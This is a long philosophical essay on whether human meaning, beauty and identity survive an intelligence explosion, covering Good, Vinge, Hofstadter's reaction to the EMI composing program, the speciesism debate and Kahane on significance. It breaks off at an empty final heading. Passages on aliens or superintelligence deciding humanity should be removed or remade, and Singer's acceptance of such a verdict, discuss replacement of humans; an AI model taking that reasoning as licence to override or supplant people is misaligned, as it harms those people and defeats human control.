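# Whether meaning, beauty and identity, as humans understand them, can survive an intelligence explosion

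## The intelligence explosion and the fear that human values would become insubstantial

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines improve machines, quickly raising their intelligence far above the human level. It would end in a superintelligence, a mind or system of minds far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Much of the writing on the subject is about safety, meaning whether such a mind would do what people want and whether people would survive it. Some thinkers worry about a loss that could come even if everyone survived. People would share the world with minds that outdid them at proof, strategy, composing music and perhaps conversation, and human ideas of beauty, meaning and personal identity might then turn out to be insubstantial. This worry is hard to state, partly because "insubstantial" can mean several things.

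### The argument for an explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and the step could repeat. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

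Good was hopeful about the intelligence explosion. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also expected that building it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he believed that the machine, like a brain, would need some physical embodiment of meaning.

An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including design. The definition doesn't establish how fast further improvements would follow. Each may be harder to find than the one before, and the process runs away only if every improvement makes possible, on average, at least one more. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, have observed that progress in a technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flat.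 In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% said Good's argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and half said it was unlikely or quite unlikely. Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew a darker conclusion from the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from people merging with their machines, or from biologists improving the human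 brain.

Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can run tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge called this point the Singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

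Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a "strongly" superhuman one differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at great speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence is about the weak kind and that the strong kind matters more. He also said he would be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. The hardware of his day might then be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress would level off before any superhuman mind emerged.

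Vinge thought the end of the human era could mean physical extinction, though that was perhaps not the possibility that scared him most. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability surviving as components of larger ones. Some would do nothing but signal processing, while others would be human-like but so one-sided that they would be considered ill today. These claims concern who would run the world and who could understand it. Showing that a song or a friendship would be worth less to the people who still had them takes further premises, which Vinge did not supply.

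Good's loop requires machines to do the designing, and by late 2026 they do part of it. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR had about eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff about fifteen times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its conclusions at length. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the assessors. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI. They saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Outsiders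 cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it might show others how to go faster. Human researchers still direct the work, with the models as assistants, as The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR reported only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. The loop has not closed, but it is much nearer to closing than it was when half of the researchers in the 2017 survey doubted the argument.

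### Hofstadter and the Chopin that was not Chopin

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, has expressed the fear about human values most clearly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music. He thought that one might, but not soon. He argued that a program that composed as Chopin or Bach did would first have to make its own way through the world and feel loneliness, longing, grief and the slow recovery after a death, because music draws its meaning from such a life. He called the idea that a cheap, mass-produced music box might produce new Chopin "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

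Sixteen years later, Hofstadter came across something uncomfortably like the music box, as he recounts in *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay in Outlook India. In the spring of 1995, he opened a book by David Cope, who taught music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and found a mazurka in the style of Chopin. Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) had composed it. Hofstadter, who had revered Chopin all his life, played it several times on the piano. He noticed a few small glitches, but the piece sounded nostalgic and slightly Polish to him, and he could find no plagiarism.

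The method also seemed simple, which made it worse. EMI takes a composer's works, chops them up and reassembles the fragments. Two constraints keep the result coherent. Each voice must flow from note to note much as voices do in the originals, and each fragment must sit roughly where similar fragments sat in the originals. Hofstadter compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours in shape and make sense in the picture. Cope's program contained many further mechanisms, and he had worked on it since 1981. Even so, Hofstadter said that if he had read about its design but never heard its output, he would have paid it little attention.

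Hofstadter began to lecture on EMI and test his audiences. When he played short two-voice pieces, some by Bach and some by EMI, about two thirds of the listeners usually picked out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he used two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all of the composition and music-theory faculty mistook EMI's piece for the Chopin. One listener had found the real Chopin graceful but less inventive than true Chopin, and had heard Chopin's lyrical melody and natural balance in EMI's piece. A student, Kala Pierson, later wrote to Hofstadter that the audience gasped when they heard the answer, and then felt a kind of "delighted horror".

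The Eastman vote is weak evidence because it involved one audience and one pair of pieces, and Hofstadter gives no count. Most people chose correctly in the Bach results, which suggests that the program often passed and often failed. Still, the vote weakens Hofstadter's earlier belief that a trained listener can hear in the notes whether they came from someone who had lived and suffered. It does less to weaken his 1979 claim about where musical meaning comes from. EMI had lived through nothing, but it worked from Chopin's own scores, and whatever life the mazurkas express may have entered the program with them. A defender of the old view could say that the faculty did hear fragments of Chopin.

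Hofstadter took no comfort in that. He had long accepted that people are machines of a kind, so a composing machine did not in itself shock him. But he had believed that the mind was too complex for anything simple to match, and in his gloomier moods he now concluded that Chopin, music and the human mind were all a lot shallower than he had thought. If EMI could produce piece after piece that moved him as Chopin's music did, he would have to reconsider all the meaning he had found in Chopin since childhood. He was surprised that most of his audiences did not seem worried at all.

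Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, revived the fear on a larger scale. Hofstadter described it to Amy Jo Kim in Game Thinking TV's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on the state of AI today* (2023). He said the new systems made him feel "diminished", like a flawed structure next to things that knew vastly more and worked vastly faster. He thought they might destroy humanity or, if not, make it "a very small phenomenon" next to an intelligence as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He came close to saying that humans deserved to be eclipsed because they constantly forget things, get confused and contradict themselves. He said he thought about this every day, almost all the time, and that it depressed him.

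Hofstadter still described himself as very frightened when the science writer John Horgan asked him, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), whether an intelligence explosion was coming. He called it "very possible." He recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us" in the way that great-great-grandchildren do. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and he now wondered about 2033.

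His opinion of the machines themselves is less steady. In 2023 he felt that something in the most advanced chatbots might merit the word "I". By mid-2025 he was telling a reader that the chatbot musings the reader had sent him were glib and empty and showed no genuine thinking. His letter, which Gary Marcus published under the title *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, added that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, suffering and joy, and a fear of death. He returned to the question in May 2026 with a short paper in a Royal Society journal, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", and Norton remarks in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals* that his answer has moved further than most people who quote him seem to know. He has been frightened on both views, because a machine with no self had composed the mazurka and one with a self would be a successor.

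### Five things that "insubstantial" can mean

Hofstadter's statements run together claims that need separate arguments. At least five are worth telling apart.

The first is that a full account of the world would explain human values away, showing them to be *unreal*. A child who learns that her mother puts the coin under the pillow learns that there is no tooth fairy, rather than how the tooth fairy works. Hofstadter fears this sort of discovery when he worries that the depth he heard in Chopin was never there.

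Another fear is that human values might be real but trivial, dwarfed by something so much larger that they hardly count. A rowing boat that a family saved for years to buy floats just as well beside an ocean liner, but it looks insignificant there. The phrase "a very small phenomenon" describes this kind of fear.

Values are *overruled* when a better judge examines and rejects them, however large or small they are. For example, a man loves the sunset painting over his sofa until a friend who has spent her life around paintings tells him it is sentimental, and he suspects she is right. Hofstadter's feeling that humans might deserve their eclipse leans toward this fear, since they would deserve it only if they failed by a standard they ought to accept.

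Human abilities become *redundant* when nobody needs them. Taxi drivers used to memorize whole cities, until satellite navigation let anyone with a phone find the way. Vinge expected the same to happen to most work, as automation reached higher and higher levels and left the truly productive jobs to an ever smaller elite. How much this matters depends on the kind of value involved. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, from final value, which it has for its own sake. A walk to the office has instrumental value because it gets a person to work, and a bus line can serve that purpose instead. If she also loves the walk for itself, it keeps that value after the bus arrives. Redundancy removes instrumental value, and it affects final value only where the two depend on each other, as they may for someone who can enjoy a task only when it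 is useful to others.

Lastly, human values might be *absent*, meaning that no one is left who shares them. A family joke disappears in this way when the last person who understood it dies, even though nobody has refuted it or found a better one. Extinction would cause this, and so might a slow change in people themselves, which is why Hofstadter keeps asking who "we" will be.

An answer to one of these fears can leave the others unanswered, and can even strengthen one of them. Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* (2026) describes an answer by the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski. Sigmund Freud counted three scientific blows to human pride, which were Copernicus's discovery that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin's that humans share ancestors with apes, and his own that the conscious ego does not control the mind. Safranski adds a fourth, that machines will surpass people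 in intelligence. He answers that people were wrong to base their special standing on intelligence, because it belongs to *Geist*, or spirit, and that a machine may be intelligent but is not conscious and has no inner world. If that is true, it is a fair reply to the charge of triviality, but it does not address the fear that EMI gave Hofstadter. Nobody at Eastman supposed that the program had an inner world, and the vote disturbed him precisely because music he had taken for a message from one soul to another had apparently come from a program without one.

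The five fears also differ in how much of an explosion they require. The fear that musical depth is unreal can arise without superintelligence, since EMI, a program of the 1980s and 1990s, was enough to raise it. Redundancy requires only machines that are good enough and cheap enough. Triviality requires the enormous gap between machine and human intelligence that Good and Vinge described. Even that gap would not be enough for a superintelligence to overrule human taste. The machine would also have to be a better judge of beauty, which Good's argument does not establish because it concerns intellectual activities. Absence could occur even if all the other fears proved unfounded. Human music could be real and important, and superior minds could admire it, in a world where no one was left to hear it as people do.

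## What it means to judge the future from a human point of view

People see a loss in a world where no one hears music as they do. A superintelligence might not, and someone who dreads such a world may wonder whether her dread is only a bias toward her own kind. The answer depends on what is meant by a human-centred view, a phrase that can express at least four claims.

### Four claims that "human-centred" can express

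The *superiority* claim is that humans are better or more important than other beings, and not only to themselves. The *exclusivity* claim is that only human interests count, so a hen's pain matters only if it troubles a person. The more modest *partiality* claim is that people may give extra weight to other humans, much as parents do to their own children. The *standpoint* claim is that human judgement has to start from human concerns and responses, because people have nothing else to start from.

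Only the standpoint claim is essential to a human-centred perspective, in the sense of judging what matters by human concerns and responses. A woman who campaigns against battery cages, for example, can accept it while rejecting the other claims. She rejects exclusivity because she thinks a hen's pain is bad for the hen whether or not any person minds, and she rejects superiority because she doesn't believe that humans rank above hens in importance. She may also reject partiality, if she thinks a hen's pain should count as much as a similar pain in a human. But her campaign began when she was horrified to see a hen that could not spread its wings, and she learned what fear and confinement are by being a person.

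Judging from a human standpoint doesn't limit people to judgments about humans, because a concept's origin doesn't determine what it is about. The Ethics Blog's *Being human, can I think nonhuman thoughts?* (2012) describes the worry that people are trapped in their humanity and sink deeper into it the more they reach out to other creatures. For example, a person who calls a dog nervous may seem to be talking about humans, since "nervous" is a human word. But the word describes a state that dogs were in before anyone had a word for it.

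Engineers use "human-centred AI" to mean a design movement whose followers try to build AI systems that people can understand, control and use for their own purposes. A designer can belong to it without having a view on whether humans matter more than other animals.

### Williams and the charge of speciesism

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of a human-centred view in *The Human Prejudice*. It began as a lecture and appeared in a collection in 2006, three years after his death.

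Williams was answering the charge of speciesism. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts, he defined it as a bias toward the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Most people now agree that a person's race or sex is no reason to count her pain for less. Singer argues that species is a biological category too, so anyone who discounts pain because a pig feels it has to explain why species is different. One explanation is that animals cannot speak. Singer and the philosopher Tom Regan replied, as Cora Diamond (1978) notes in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, that some humans with brain damage cannot speak either, so anyone who relies on this difference would have to treat those humans as they treat animals.

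Williams starts by giving up the claim that humans are superior. Humans could be important or unimportant in absolute terms only from a cosmic point of view, and he thinks there is no such view. Humans are important to themselves, and people who favour humans need not mean more than that. Humans can therefore value things without a cosmic justification. In a summary for the University of Oregon, he said that those who call the preference for humans a prejudice are themselves trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

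This rebuts the charge that people who favor humanity secretly believe humans have cosmic importance. It does not show that their preference is justified, since a racist could also deny that his race has cosmic importance and say that it simply matters more to him.

Williams answers that the preference for humans has a different structure. Racists and sexists seldom treated "he's black" or "she's a woman" as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they invented false claims about intelligence or moral weakness that served to protect their power. "It's a human being" works as a reason by itself, and people don't support it with claims of that kind. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, objected in "What Do We Owe the Gods?" (2009) that this difference is an accident. Racists could treat race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could invent bad theories, for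 example that only humans have souls. Christopher Grau, who quotes the exchange at length in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference does not prove the human preference innocent. The reply is fair to Williams, but it means the difference in structure does little to justify the preference, since a racist who dropped his theories about intelligence and said only "he's one of us" would be more candid but morally no better.

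Another difference is that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals cannot, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. For Williams, the only moral question about animals is therefore how humans should treat them, while a man who thinks the only moral question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced. This difference is real, but it concerns who can take part in the argument, and a creature that cannot argue can still suffer. It also holds only as long as no other species can argue. Williams says that humans merely happen to live on an "evolutionary plateau", and a superintelligence would end that arrangement.

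### What would replace "human"

Williams makes a stronger argument when he asks what his critics would put in place of being human. Singer proposes mental capacities such as self-awareness, rationality and a sense of oneself as lasting through time. A being that has them is a person, whatever its species, and *personism* is the view that personhood is what counts. Williams asks why these capacities should matter if being human does not. Perhaps they matter because people prize them, but people prize being human too. Or perhaps the world is simply better for containing them, but that brings back the idea of absolute importance and flatters humans by attaching it to talents they happen to have.

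In a third answer, which Grau quotes, Savulescu says that pain is bad and that its badness gives people a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about and even if there is no cosmic spectator. Similarly, Thomas Nagel, in a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, says that Singer takes the phrase "the point of view of the universe" from the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick but uses it as a metaphor for the human ability to care impartially about every creature that can feel.

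Williams rejected Savulescu's kind of reason. He held that someone has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by sound deliberation from what already moves her. What moves her includes loyalties, projects and patterns of feeling as well as desires, and deliberation can change it. Philosophers still disagree about whether all reasons depend on what moves people. Grau adds that if some don't, a reason to care about human beings as such could be one of them. So Williams has not refuted personism, but personists need a theory of reasons as much as he does.

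Utilitarians sometimes explain impartial concern by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and takes on every creature's suffering equally. Williams says that taking on all the world's suffering for even a few seconds would be unendurable, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. Singer replies that he has never held that only suffering counts. He says his observer would also take in pleasures and satisfactions, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want everything destroyed. Grau defends Williams by arguing that a sane, decent agent who felt all that pain would find little consolation in the pleasures. He compares this to Alyosha's refusal, in *The Brothers Karamazov*, to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

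Grau's defence assumes an observer who feels suffering as a human would, but Singer needs only a way of weighing interests. A nurse in an emergency room can judge which of two patients is worse off without feeling the pain of either. A less dramatic part of Williams's argument still holds, because it does not depend on whether the observer would destroy the planet. Williams says that people already have reasons to extend their sympathies to animals, and that this is a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests.

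### Aliens who are wiser and kinder than people

Williams ends with a hypothetical example about visitors from space. If they come to destroy humanity, as in the film *Independence Day*, the ethics are easy and people defend themselves. He then imagines visitors who are kind but repulsive, with faces that seem to seethe with worms. They want to live rather closely with humans, and perhaps to make the world more disgusting by human standards.

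In a harder case, the aliens look pleasant enough and are benevolent, reasonable and far more experienced at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of their cultural peculiarities. People would divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters rallying under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks this would be an ethical appeal to species loyalty. In his view, people already rely on that idea whenever they give someone special consideration for being human, but have never had to spell it out because no other species could make the same appeal.

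Finally, Williams supposes that the aliens, who know human history well, conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who tries to judge by principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If she were reluctant, she could not be sure that her reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" A superintelligence that was also wise would closely resemble these aliens, except that people would have built it.

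Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right," and Grau admires his candour. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity should be removed. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he says, people should have the courage to reject the instinct of the tribe and accept the decision.

That objection is hard to dismiss, because any group can ask which side someone is on. A slave-owner could have asked it of a neighbour who was beginning to doubt slavery. Loyalty explains why people resist, and it may make their lives richer, but it doesn't show that they are right. Williams concedes much of this. He claims only that loyalty to the species is a coherent ethical idea, and he grants that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties.

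The case is also a bigger problem for utilitarians than for others who believe in universal principles. Someone who holds that no rational being may be killed for the general good can refuse the aliens without appealing to her species. Williams notes that principles shared with the aliens might support no more than a non-aggression pact. In any real encounter, people would also have only the aliens' word that removing humanity was for the best.

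The case of aliens who would remake people without killing anyone is harder to answer. According to Grau, Savulescu passes over it by treating the change as the removal of a single prejudice, against other species. The standpoint claim matters even from the aliens' side, because to be benevolent toward people they have to know what is good for people, and that depends at least partly on what people care about. A village that painlessly forgot its language and festivals would have lost something, even if the peace it gained was worth the loss. The aliens might be right on balance, but they could not show this without considering human concerns.

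### What people would owe to the gods

In his title, Savulescu asks what people would owe to beings so far above them that they would resemble gods. He also asks why loyalty to humans should be more respectable than any other group loyalty once such beings exist. In passages that Grau quotes, he argues that being human is a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that such facts have no moral significance in themselves. He argues that self-awareness and rationality are morally significant, so a morality of persons "is not an arbitrary club".

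He supports this with a variation on one of Williams's examples. In the original, people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building mobilize to save them without asking anything more about them. If the people inside are permanently unconscious, Savulescu argues, the call to mobilize every resource seems far less compelling, which suggests that personhood was the reason to save them all along. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Savulescu (2016) add a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. They think a rescuer who has to choose between the alien and a permanently unconscious human must save the alien.

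Savulescu goes further and treats moral status as a matter of degree. On that view, he writes, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", and humans might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue their own line. He still thinks people may resist aliens who try to kill them, but on grounds of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally justified.

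The step from personhood to degrees of status is the weakest part of Savulescu's case. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if people may eat animals because the animals are less clever, then sufficiently clever visitors may eat people. Williams replied that a meat-eater may be relying on how much animals understand, not on how far they fall below humans. A personist can say the same about the right to live. If self-awareness and reason are enough for full moral status, a mind a million times cleverer than a human's has no stronger claim. Few people think a brilliant physicist deserves a donated kidney more than a hospital cleaner does. Humans can therefore refuse to rank below the gods without appealing to species. Machines with self-awareness and reason would also meet this threshold, and *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that some possible AIs deserve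 moral consideration similar to that of human beings, because only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason not to trade humans for something better. He thought people are right to have a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist. Pugh and colleagues, who discuss his view, give the example of the Great Pyramid, which there would be reason to keep even if a grander pyramid could stand only on the same spot. A family may also keep a worn dining table, which has little value to anyone else, because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought that humans have both kinds of value, and one of his reasons for preserving them was "that they are us". Pugh and colleagues suspect that this may be mere attachment to the status quo. Cohen himself allowed that a large enough gain could justify replacing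 a valuable thing, though people should still regret the loss. His argument therefore gives some reason to keep existing humans rather than replace them with superior successors, but it doesn't rule out replacing them.

### Family, species and race

Defenders of partiality toward humans often compare the species to a family. Most people think that a man who can save either his drowning brother or two drowning strangers is permitted to save his brother. If kinship can justify that choice, perhaps common humanity can justify favoring humans.

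Jeff McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that some relationships give people special reasons to favor one another, but he doubts that belonging to the same species is one of them. Parents and children have a close personal bond, and members of a culture share values, but members of a species share only ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, which makes species much more like race. McMahan says loyalty to the species may be useful because it leads people to look after the weakest humans, but he thinks the harm it does to animals is probably greater.

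In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan writes that special ties strengthen the reasons to help someone far more than the reasons not to harm her. A mother has more reason to feed her own child than a stranger's, but she has almost as much reason not to kill the stranger's child as not to kill her own. So even a strong loyalty to humans would not entitle people to abuse other beings that can suffer or think.

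Pugh and colleagues try to defend a limited partiality toward humans. They imagine a burning building from which there is time to save either a human person or an alien person, but not both. It seems permissible to choose the human. They suggest that this is because humans developed their distinctive capacities together, through a biological and cultural history that no other species shares. But this reason is weak, and it applies only once people have met their duties to persons of every kind. They offer it tentatively and admit that it may be the old bias under another name.

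Partiality also gives a superintelligence no direct reason to favour humans, even if it gives humans a reason to look after each other in a world of superior minds. McMahan observes that a special relationship gives reasons only to those who stand in it, so ties among humans would give Martians no direct reason to favour humans. And if a common history permits humans to favour one another, it also permits a society of machines with its own history to favour machines.

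### Diamond on the importance of being human

The American philosopher Cora Diamond rejects an assumption behind much of this dispute, that "human being" is a biological label with no moral content of its own. Her paper *The Importance of Being Human* (1991) describes the argument she opposes, in which "human" refers either to membership of a species, which is morally irrelevant, or to capacities such as reasoning and self-consciousness, which would matter equally in any species. In both cases, according to this argument, ethics would do better to talk about persons.

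Diamond replies with facts about how people live, such as that they do not eat their dead, an example Grau takes from her earlier paper. A corpse cannot reason or suffer, so no capacity on the personist's list explains why. Refusing to eat the dead is part of how people understand what a human being is, and that understanding also covers someone who has lost speech and reason through injury. As Alice Crary explains in *Animals*, Diamond also thinks that simply being an animal, human or non-human, is morally significant.

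Grau uses this view to answer the charge that species is arbitrary. Savulescu imagines that half of the people now alive turn out to be made of silicon. He expects that nobody would mind very much, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau concludes only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter, because everyone would go on regarding the silicon people as human in the ordinary sense. If he is right, the ordinary sense might also include some artificial minds that had grown up among people, which bears on Hofstadter's question of who "we" will be.

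McMahan replies, also in Grau, that when a moral theory conflicts with a practice, the practice may be at fault. This is sometimes true. People once had rich moral ideas of what a slave or a nobleman was, and those ideas deserved to be abandoned. But the critics who overturned them appealed to other things people cared about, such as fairness and sympathy, so even a severe critic of human practice can argue from within it. Diamond's view has another advantage. It doesn't depend on humans being the best at anything, so the arrival of a superintelligence would not make a person less of a human being.

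### The version that survives

Neither Williams nor Diamond needs the claim that humans are superior. An intelligence explosion would remove that claim's most familiar support, the belief that humans are the cleverest beings on Earth. Williams and Diamond also reject exclusivity. Partiality remains as a permission to help humans first, but only when other things are nearly equal.

The standpoint claim holds up best, as long as it is about where judgement starts and not where it must end. Singer's own campaign for animals fits the claim, because he asks people to apply consistently a compassion they already feel, and Nagel points out that some of them do change their lives. A much wiser being could also change human minds by argument, so people who start from human concerns might not keep them all. It is a further question whether that being could be right about human life in a way that no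 human could ever come to recognize. Williams's theory of reasons implies that people would have no reason to accept such a verdict, while Savulescu's allows that they might have one.

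## Significance: whether being surpassed makes human life trivial

A being much wiser than people might make human life look small just by existing, even if it never judged that life. Hofstadter feared this when he imagined humanity as "a very small phenomenon". The argument behind this fear is that superior minds will achieve and experience far more than people do, and that a thing's significance depends on how it compares with everything else. The conclusion is that human life will become trivial and will therefore matter less than it does now.

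### Whether superior minds would add more value

A superintelligence would achieve more than people almost by definition, but nobody knows whether it would be conscious, so it might not experience more than they do.

This uncertainty matters because many philosophers think that only minds, or things that minds enjoy, have final value. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, quotes W. D. Ross's view that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Other planets may have trillions of magnificent canyons, but Kahane thinks it would be absurd to feel insignificant because of them. On this view, if a superintelligence felt nothing, the symphonies it wrote that no one heard would also give us little reason to feel insignificant. But Kant and others place immense value on rational agency itself, and someone who agrees with them might value a reasoning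 machine even if it had no feelings.

An unconscious machine could still be important because of its effects. A dyke isn't conscious, but the village behind it may depend on it more than on any villager. To consider the argument in its strongest form, though, we can suppose that the machines are conscious and that their lives go very well.

### Value and significance

Kahane's main point is that significance differs from value. A pain is bad because of how it feels, so it is equally bad in a giant or a Lilliputian, and in a small universe or an infinite one. Significance is how much attention and concern a thing deserves, which depends on what else exists. A stain on a suit may deserve a moment's annoyance, but someone who has just witnessed a terrible tragedy should not be thinking about it.

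Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, defines importance more exactly. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with the other things in that domain. His example is the playwright Ben Jonson, who would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even though Jonson's plays would have been no better.

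Significance depends on comparison, but intrinsic value doesn't depend on it in the same way. Significance also varies with the domain, which may be a family, a country or the whole universe. A grandmother's ninetieth birthday is important to her family but doesn't make the national news. Superior minds could make human affairs a minor episode in the history of the universe, but the birthday would still be just as important to her family.

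The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey said that he felt no humility before the heavens, because stars cannot think or love. Kahane agrees that the size of the universe, which people usually blame when they feel small under the stars, is irrelevant. He points out that the universe is nearly empty. If the only minds are on Earth, humans have immense cosmic significance despite being small. If there are many other civilizations, human significance is greatly diluted, and it shrinks further if their achievements dwarf human ones. An intelligence explosion would create minds with such achievements. Ramsey's reason for feeling no humility would not apply to a superintelligence, which could certainly think.

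Some philosophers connect importance with power instead. David Benatar and Nick Hughes argue that people worry about their cosmic insignificance because nothing they do has much effect beyond the Earth. On that account, a superintelligence that spread through the galaxy would be cosmically significant, and people who stayed on Earth would not. Kahane replies by imagining a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its operators would have enormous power, but it wouldn't matter how they moved the planets. Power makes something important only when it affects something of value. Hughes allows, in The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, that humanity may be significant for its value even though every individual's causal influence is tiny.

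### What happens to a hundred units of value

Suppose human life as a whole contains 100 units of value and nothing else has any. Machines then add 9,900 units through lives of their own and leave human life unchanged. The human share of all value falls from 100% to 1%, but human life still contains 100 units.

Nobody can measure value in units, but the numbers help distinguish the share from the total. The table adds three other possible outcomes.

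| What happens | Human total | Machine total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are all there is | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Machines flourish and leave people as they were | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Machines flourish and improve human lives | 150 | 9,900 | 1.5% |
| Machines flourish and take things people need | 60 | 9,900 | 0.6% |
| There are no machines, and a catastrophe ruins most human lives | 10 | 0 | 100% |

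If only the share mattered, the catastrophe would be as good for humans as the original situation, and much better than a future in which machines improved human lives. Hardly anyone would choose the catastrophe over that future for their children. If machines leave people alone, every friendship and every meal is as good as it was before.

Kahane points out that almost every individual is already insignificant even on the scale of the Earth, because there are billions of other humans. The world's population has grown about fivefold since 1900, which cut each person's share of humanity by roughly four fifths, yet few people feel this as a loss.

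One way to apply Kahane's definition is to measure the difference a thing makes by how much value would be missing if it had never existed. Without humans there would have been no machines, so by this measure humanity accounts for all 10,000 units. Most of the credit would go to the generations that built the machines, and if the machines' lives were miserable, those generations would deserve the blame.

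### The best case for caring about share

Even if the machines leave people as they were, people may lose some of their value. Kahane suggests that humans might be more valuable for being rare, as a broken antique statue is more valuable if few others like it exist. If some of the 100 units came from being the only intelligent life, the machines would reduce the human total itself, perhaps to 90. But machines would make intelligence more common without making human life more common, so any value that comes from the rarity of human life would remain. It is also doubtful that rarity adds to the worth of people as it does to the worth of antiques, since a second baby does not make the first worth less.

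A more serious worry is that as the number of valuable things grows, each gets a smaller share of anyone's concern. A broken wrist hurts just as much on the night of a train crash, but the patient waits longer for treatment. If impartial minds made the big decisions, everything the machines cared about would outweigh everything human by 99 to 1 whenever the two conflicted. Human extinction would once have ended all value, but it would now remove only 1% of it. Kahane accepts that in a crowded universe it would make little difference whether humans continued to exist. The people who died would lose as much as ever, but others would have less reason to make saving them a priority. Humanity's share of total value matters here because it could affect how much of their 100 units people got to keep.

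Some human goals also depend on comparison with others. Kahane says that a philosopher's footnote to a footnote to Plato means more if thousands of other civilizations haven't already worked through the same ideas. A climber who finds a tent on a summit she thought was unclimbed has lost something she wanted, although the view is the same. This loss is real, but it falls on people who wanted to be first or best, and most people never expected to be either. Losing useful work would affect many more people, for other reasons.

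Even the status humans would lose is modest. Kahane says that if humans are the most important beings in the universe, this is a lucky accident, and it means only that they are better than cosmic dust or slightly ahead of the apes.

### Nagel on whether life needs a larger point

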